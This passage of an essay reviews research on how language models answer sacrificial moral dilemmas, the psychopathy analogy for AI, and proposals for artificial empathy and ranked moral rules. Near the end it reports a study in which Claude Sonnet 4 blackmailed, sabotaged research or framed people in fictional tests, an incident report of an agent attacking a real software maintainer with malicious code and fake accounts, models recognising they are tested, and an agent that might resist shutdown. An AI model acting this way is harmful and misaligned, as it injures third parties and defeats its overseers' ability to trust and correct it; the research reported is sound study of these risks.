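Ratings and choices use different scales, so only the broad patterns can be compared. The answers from Claude Opus 5 and the two GPT models are firmly against the sacrifice in the Rwanda dilemma, which divided people, and roughly neutral or mildly in favour of it in the lifeboat dilemma, where most people refused.

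The exception is Gemini 3 Flash, which rated the Rwanda sacrifice almost completely acceptable, chose the same option in its free-text answer, and gave reasons based on the best overall outcome. It did, however, reject breaking the rule in the Robin Hood dilemma. Every dilemma in the set offers some greater good in return for breaking a rule, so the results cannot show whether Gemini would also accept pointless harm, which people with psychopathic traits accept more often than others do.

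In two other studies, models responded strongly to norms or to outcomes. *CORDA* (2026) told models which moral norms to follow and how to rank them. The models easily followed norms such as avoiding direct personal harm, which the paper attributes to safety training, but were less consistent at minimising the proportion of people harmed. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) added details about severe consequences to moral scenarios. In a case about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, people's views shifted moderately, while some of the larger commercial models completely reversed their preference.

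These language models therefore differ from people with psychopathic traits in both respects, although neither study used the CNI model. An exaggerated response to consequences also differs from the average person's response.

### Groups of models

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) studied how models answer the CNI dilemmas and the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale after discussion. The researchers tested GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, QwQ and two versions of Qwen. Two or three copies of the same model discussed each dilemma for six rounds and tried to agree, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a single copy. In personal dilemmas, all six models rated the sacrifice as more acceptable after discussion, though for GPT-4.1 the increase was significant only in groups of three. Overall, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times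 those for a single copy. Ratings in impersonal dilemmas did not change significantly.

Human groups also accept more sacrifices than individuals. A study using the CNI model found that this came entirely from greater sensitivity to consequences. For the language models, the cause is much less clear. On the Oxford scale, agreement with instrumental harm rose significantly in five of the six models. According to the text, impartial beneficence rose as well, but the results for individual models show no significant increase in any of them and a significant fall in three.

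If the individual results are right, discussion moved most of the models towards the part of utilitarianism associated with psychopathy in people, without strengthening the part associated with concern for everyone. But this change is relative to each model's own starting point, so it does not show that the groups scored high by human standards.

In the CNI results, ratings across the models rose significantly only in cases where acting both respects the norm and produces the better outcome (p = 0.045). Keshmirian and colleagues interpret this as greater sensitivity to consequences, but under the CNI model, greater sensitivity to norms or a greater readiness to act would also make people act more often in such cases. The results do not show that the groups had the weak response to norms and consequences found in people with psychopathic traits.

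### Can human tests measure a model's traits?

There is a reasonable case for giving models the same tests as people, because identical questions allow a direct comparison. Researchers can also repeat the questions thousands of times with small variations, far more than a human participant would tolerate. Models also seem to have fairly stable views for the tests to measure. When Huang let them answer in their own words, they committed to one option 97.5% of the time, and these answers agreed well with their ratings (a typical correlation of 0.87).

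The main objection is that similar answers can have different causes. A person may refuse to push the man out of sympathy or because the act itself is repellent. A model may refuse because its developers trained it to avoid endorsing violence, or because refusal is the usual answer in the text it learned from. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) points out that language models tend to reproduce the most frequent word patterns in their training data. That data probably includes the trolley cases and decades of discussion about them, so a model may repeat a familiar answer without working through the case. New dilemmas would reduce this problem, but researchers would have to collect new human answers for comparison.

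Fluent moral language is not enough to show what produced an answer, a point Cleckley made about his psychopathic patients. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 American adults pairs of explanations of why an act was wrong, one by a student and one by GPT-4, without saying that a computer had written any of them. The participants rated GPT-4's explanations as better on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness.

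A preference for "no" could make a model look psychopathic on the CNI measures. Suppose a model answers half the questions with an automatic "no", and the other half like Anna, the imaginary person with a C of 0.30, an N of 0.50 and an I of 0.50. If "yes" always means acting, the model's chance of acting is half of Anna's in every version. The formulas then give a C of 0.15, an N of 0.21 and an I of 0.87. The model would look much less sensitive than Anna to both consequences and norms, although its moral priorities are the same as hers when its answer isn't automatic. The very high I suggests another explanation, since psychopathic traits would lower I slightly. Researchers could check for a preference for "no" by rewording half the questions so that "no" means acting.

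Psychopathy questionnaires are even less suitable. An item such as "I like to see fist-fights" asks about experiences and pleasures that a chatbot has not been shown to have. Agreeing with such items usually raises the score, so a model that favours "no" will look unusually free of psychopathic traits. Models also favour "no" outside moral dilemmas. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they lean towards "no" whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. In English, changing neutral A/B options to yes and no increased the number of "no" answers by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Even if a model's score stayed the same when the items were reworded, researchers would need to check it against the model's behaviour, because the link between questionnaire answers and callous behaviour was established in people.

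## What do the findings imply for designing artificial moral agents?

The findings give fairly strong support to the advice that designers should not use an artificial agent's answer to a standard sacrificial dilemma to judge how it treats people. They give much less support to proposals that use psychopathy to diagnose what is wrong with machines, or autism as a model for better ones. These proposals look for a software equivalent of a difference between groups of people, and the resemblance may be slight.

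### Making other people's needs count

Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* describes researchers at the University of Southern California who think machines are dangerous because other people's pain does not matter to them, which is also why psychopaths are supposed to be dangerous. Developers usually teach a chatbot to predict people's emotions and reply sympathetically, but a callous person can learn to do that too and still hurt people. Antonio Damasio, who proposed the somatic marker hypothesis, and Kingson Man therefore suggested in 2019 that a machine should have something of its own to lose. It would monitor internal variables that represent its "health" and act to keep them in balance.

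A machine that protects its own health still has no reason to protect anyone else's. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested what would supply one, using two simulated agents. One of them has food, which it can eat or pass to a partner who has none, and both run low on energy from time to time. The researchers rewarded the first agent for reducing its need and compared four versions:

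- Only its own energy counted.
- It could also observe the partner's energy, a stand-in for cognitive empathy.
- It could not observe the partner's energy, but half of the partner's need counted as its own, a stand-in for affective empathy.
- It could observe the partner's energy, and half of the partner's need counted as its own.

In the first two versions, the agent rarely passed any food. In the third it passed food often but indiscriminately, and in the fourth it passed more when the partner was low. In a harder task, the agent had to carry the food to its partner and infer the partner's state from outward signs. The pair lasted about 350 steps when the agent had only information about its partner, about 2,150 when it shared only the partner's need, and 2,600 to 2,800 with both.

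The experiment shows that knowing about another's need does not by itself produce help. But the positive result is close to being built in, because the researchers made the partner's need part of what the agent had to reduce:

total need = own need + 0.5 × partner's need

This kind of empathy would also not make an agent refuse the footbridge sacrifice. Suppose a designer extends the formula to six people, and each death adds 10 to the victim's need. Pushing the man adds 5 to the agent's total, while letting the five workers die adds 25, so the agent pushes. People with greater empathic concern are more likely to refuse, apparently because sympathy favours the person the story singles out, whereas the formula counts all six people equally.

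In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue that care for others could develop from vulnerability. If an agent's surroundings can damage or destroy it, the agent has to keep its future options open. Other agents can widen those options by cooperating, so protecting them is a good long-term way for the agent to protect itself. Christov-Moore and colleagues also expect such an agent to avoid drastic, irreversible actions.

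Yoshida and Man's results count somewhat against this. In one of their simulations, both agents could move around and each sometimes needed the other to feed it, but they learned to help each other only when they shared each other's needs. The test was somewhat unfair because the researchers rewarded improvements in energy rather than survival, so an agent gained little by keeping a useful partner alive.

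A more basic problem is that a robot whose care depends on usefulness would have little reason to care for a frail patient, who can do little to widen its options. Yet Christov-Moore and colleagues mention eldercare as an application. They also acknowledge that an agent with a drive to persist might resist being shut down, though they think a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous. In imagined dilemmas, psychopathic traits were most strongly linked to sacrifices that also saved the decision-maker. Giving a machine a drive to persist would make self-preservation a motive in its decisions too.

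### Learning empathy from people

In *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy*, Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio (2021) write that "all machines by default are psychopaths" and propose that machines learn empathy from human behaviour instead of moral theory. They favour cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries to promote what a person values without knowing at first what that is. The robot has to work it out from what the person does and teaches. They also suggest an exercise in which a person and a language model take turns telling the story of a hard moral choice the person once made. The model scores well if the resulting story is close to the person's own account.

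The storytelling exercise rewards accurate prediction, which a swindler needs too. The learning method also gives the robot the objective of serving the person, but the robot will then adopt any indifference that person has towards others.

Gonier and colleagues tested the storytelling on GPT-3, an early language model. In one story, a child shoots a rabbit with a blow gun. GPT-3 continued a neutral opening with a narrator who found it "pretty cool" to hit something, but when the opening mentioned regret, the narrator was ashamed and disgusted. The model seems to have matched the tone of its prompt, so a remorseful passage is poor evidence of how it would treat an animal or a person. Gonier and colleagues accept that there may be no way to distinguish imitated empathy from real empathy.

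Imitating human empathy might be a poor goal, even if a machine could do it well. *Computer says "No"* (2022), a critique of empathetic chatbots, points out that empathy is prejudiced, and that knowing what hurts people helps anyone who wants to hurt them. It considers the psychologist Paul Bloom's alternative, rational compassion, which means wanting people to do well without sharing their feelings. This seems the better model for a machine that allocates hospital beds, since human empathy might favour the patient with the most moving story.

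### Autistic empathy as a model

Schmidtke and Coelho (2022), in *Scales and Hedges in a Logic with Analogous Semantics*, suggest autistic empathy as the model for a machine that does no harm. They accept the empathy imbalance hypothesis, which holds that autistic people have weak cognitive empathy but strong affective empathy, and they describe psychopathy as the reverse. Their proposed system translates sentences into positions on scales. "Kill", for example, moves someone to the bottom of a scale of health. The system links a loss of health to pain, and links causing pain to others to disgust at whoever caused it.

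In the trolley case, both options cause pain, so the system places itself lower on the moral scale whichever it chooses. Schmidtke and Coelho concede that such a machine would probably give peculiar answers to these dilemmas, because some researchers expect both autistic and psychopathic people to make more sacrificial choices. The evidence on whether autistic adults do so is inconclusive.

The larger difficulty is that disgust at both options does not determine which one to take. The designer still has to decide how much worse five deaths are than one, and whether pushing someone is worse than standing by. Designers also have no reason to copy the weaker half of the profile, because a machine that fails to notice fear cannot respond to it. Yoshida and Man's agent helped most accurately when it had both kinds of empathy.

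Autistic people could equally well inspire the opposite design. In Kennett's argument, conscientious autistic people use reflection to work out what they owe to others, which is closer to following explicit principles than to sharing feelings.

### Ranking the rules

A designer can also write down moral rules and rank them. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) does this for 98 simulated dilemmas based on the trolley problem. In one, a trolley will kill five people. The agent can do nothing, divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill three, or push one bystander in front of it. One rule forbids harming anyone personally, and the other penalizes deaths in proportion to their number.

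Each option gets a score from 0 to 1 on each rule. Doing nothing and diverting the trolley score 1 on personal harm, and pushing scores 0. The score for deaths is 1 minus a fifth of the number who die. The higher-ranked rule then gets a weight of 200 and the lower-ranked one a weight of 1, and dividing the weighted total by 201 gives these results:

| Option | Deaths | Personal harm ranked first | Deaths ranked first |
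|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Divert the trolley | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The advantage of the ranking is that anyone can see what the designer decided. If avoiding personal harm ranks first, the best option is to divert the trolley, as most people would in the switch case. If the ranks are swapped, the best option is to push the person.

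A strict ranking is also rigid. With personal harm weighted first, a 1% chance of pushing someone subtracts 2 points before the division, while saving everyone on the track adds only 1. Such an agent should accept any number of deaths to avoid a tiny risk of harming someone personally. Few people who refuse to push the man hold a view that absolute. Getting an agent to follow the ranking is a separate problem, and Rosen and colleagues report that standard methods for training safe agents had important limitations.

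Rules also have to fit situations that nobody foresaw. An article in Scientific American about a robot guided by an ethical principle argues that programmers could hardly foresee every choice it will have to make. Forbidding robots from doing anything that could raise an ethical concern would prevent some harm, but also much useful work. Artificial empathy is meant to fill the gaps in the rules, but its designers still have to decide whose needs count and how much.

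### How far is a machine like a psychopath?

Nerantzi (2025), in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, gives the most careful version of the comparison. She limits it to callous people who can plan well and lead fairly ordinary lives, and to AI agents that choose the best means to a given goal. She argues that both lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion but can reason about how to achieve their goals. She stresses that the likeness is not literal, because psychopathic people are conscious and have feelings, even if some are weaker, whereas there is not enough evidence that AI systems feel anything.

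The comparison's claims about psychopaths are also uncertain. Nerantzi relies partly on the claim that psychopaths cannot tell moral rules from conventional ones, but later work with prisoners did not support it. Researchers also still disagree about whether people with clinical psychopathy lack empathy.

Another difference is that a manipulative person usually wants something for himself, while an AI agent's goal usually comes from somebody else. Nerantzi gives the example of an agent that manipulates a market because its goal is to maximise profit. Calling that agent a psychopath puts the fault in its character and draws attention away from whoever made profit its only goal.

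Chatbots also don't have a fixed personality in the way people do. Crable describes work by Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student, who found it easy to get chatbots to adopt psychopathic, narcissistic or manipulative personas, but instructions to be exceptionally kind made them only neutral.

These labels can also hurt people. Headlines about psychopathic AI portray psychopaths as heartless calculators, which the evidence on offenders does not support. Calling a machine "autistic" because it is literal or follows rules revives the idea that autistic people are like machines, although autistic adults value care for others as much as non-autistic adults do. Schmidtke and Coelho mean their comparison as praise, but it still treats a varied group of people as a single type. A designer can instead say that a system ignores harm to bystanders, which is also more useful to whoever has to fix it.

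### Two agents with the same answer

The comparison with psychopathy is most misleading for a machine that maximises welfare. Such a machine would respond only to consequences. People with stronger psychopathic traits respond less to moral norms, and they respond to consequences about as much as other people do, or less.

Two hypothetical programs run the hospital in the earlier dilemma about the student with a rare virus. The first adds up everyone's health, including the student's, and chooses the action with the highest total. The second is built to contain infections and gives no weight to any harm it causes. The table adds a third program, which never kills and always saves the person in front of it.

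| Version | Totals welfare | Contains infections, ignores harm | Never kills, always saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the student to stop a deadly virus | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kill her to stop stomach cramps | No | Yes | No |
| Save her at the risk of spreading cramps | Yes | No | Yes |
| Save her at the risk of spreading a deadly virus | No | No | Yes |

Someone who asked only about the deadly virus would conclude that the first two programs have the same values. Their answers differ when the harm brings no net benefit, because the second program would kill a patient to prevent stomach cramps. People with psychopathic traits reject most pointless harm, so they don't match either program. But they accept it more often than other people do, so they differ from the average person in the direction of the second program rather than the first.

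The welfare maximiser is also dangerous, because it acts on estimates that can be wrong. If killing one person might save five, it will kill whenever it estimates the chance of success at above 20%. Suppose it faces 100 such cases and estimates the chance at 25% in each. It expects to kill 100 people and save 125. If the true chance is 15%, it will save only about 75, and about 25 more people will die than if it had done nothing. Human reluctance to kill protects against this sort of overconfidence, so a designer who leaves it out needs some other protection.

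### What to specify and test

Each of these differences between agents calls for its own decision by the designer and its own set of test cases.

| What to specify | What to vary in the tests |
|---|---|
| How much outcomes count | The number of people saved, down to none, with the same harm |
| Which harms to rule out | The means, such as force or deception, with the same outcome |
| When to step in | Whether the agent would have to cause a harm or stop one |
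| How to handle doubt | The chance that the sacrifice will work |
| How much its own task or survival counts | Whether the better outcome requires it to give up the task or be switched off |
| What counts as noticing harm | Whether the case states the harm or leaves the agent to infer it |

Language models are biased towards answering "no", so the tests should also vary whether "yes" or "no" means acting. The last two rows go beyond the usual dilemmas because a program could pass every trolley test and still put its task before people's lives, or fail to recognise that anyone is in danger.

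The research on people supports testing artificial agents separately for properties such as honesty and concern about harm, because it shows that the same answer can have different causes. It does not show that a machine's properties will occur together as human traits do. Callous people also tend to be manipulative, but a program that ignores harm to bystanders may be honest.

### From moral answers to conduct

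Answers to imagined dilemmas only weakly predict what people do, so a designer also needs to know whether teaching a model to reason about ethics changes its behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, and it did so in 22% of attempts.

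Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much training text it fell to about 1%. The researchers got the same improvement from far fewer conversations in which the model gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. None of these conversations put the model itself in a dilemma, so the training carried over from advising people to its own conduct.

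The quality of the advice mattered a lot. The researchers had a model rewrite each reply to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude, and without this step the rate was 19%. The model trained on advice also behaved better than the others on a broader set of tests, so it is less likely to have only learned to pass one kind of test.

This is good evidence that training in ethical reasoning can improve conduct, but the conduct took place in fictional scenarios. None of the tests involved sacrificing one person to save several, so the study does not show which answer the training would favour in the footbridge case. It also does not show that the model acts *because of* the reasons it gives. The examples may have changed what kind of character the model plays, which would fit the study's finding that Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a different name.

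A model's actions can also differ from its answers. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that some agents had attacked real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had access to the open internet and the testers had switched off some safety filters. One model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

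After replaying the scenario, AISI reported in October on why this had happened. When the researchers asked the model separately, it often called such an attack harmful. But telling it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often.

This is only analogous to the idea that psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care, and there is a more ordinary explanation. Kutasov and colleagues found that nearly all of the training meant to make Claude 4 harmless consisted of conversations, so it carried over poorly to tasks in which the model used tools. Mythos 5 is a later model, but it too may have learned to give the right answer in conversation without learning to apply it while carrying out a task. If so, the remedy is different training, which does not require giving the model feelings.

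Conduct is also hard to test. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often but were more likely to say they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognising the test.

### How people judge machines that sacrifice

People hold machines to slightly different standards than they hold each other. *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments in which 316 people were told about a runaway train. Participants expected a robot more than a person to sacrifice one life for several, and they blamed the robot more than the person if it did not. They blamed a person more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing.

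People can expect a machine to make the sacrifice and still distrust it. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*, ran four studies with 2,604 people. Participants trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, and were especially wary of advisers, human or AI, who gave utilitarian advice. Even participants who agreed with an AI adviser's decision expected to disagree with it more in future than with a human adviser.

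A designer therefore cannot please everyone by choosing one answer. A rescue robot that refuses to divert the train may be blamed for five deaths, while an adviser that recommends the sacrifice may lose people's trust in everything else it says. People can reasonably want different things from the two roles, and someone who asks for advice may want to know that the adviser would not sacrifice them.

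Research on human leaders suggests that this distrust applies to only one part of utilitarianism. In a study of nearly 24,000 people in 22 countries during the Covid-19 pandemic, Everett, Colombatto and colleagues (2021) found that leaders lost trust when they endorsed harming some people to help a greater number, but gained trust when they endorsed helping everyone equally, wherever they lived. If people judge machines the same way, a system could give everyone's welfare equal weight without losing trust, as long as it had firm limits on the harm it would do.

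Public trust is still a poor measure of whether a machine is trustworthy. A developer could win trust by training a chatbot to say it would never push the man, but that answer would reveal as little about the chatbot's conduct as Mythos 5's answers did about its own.
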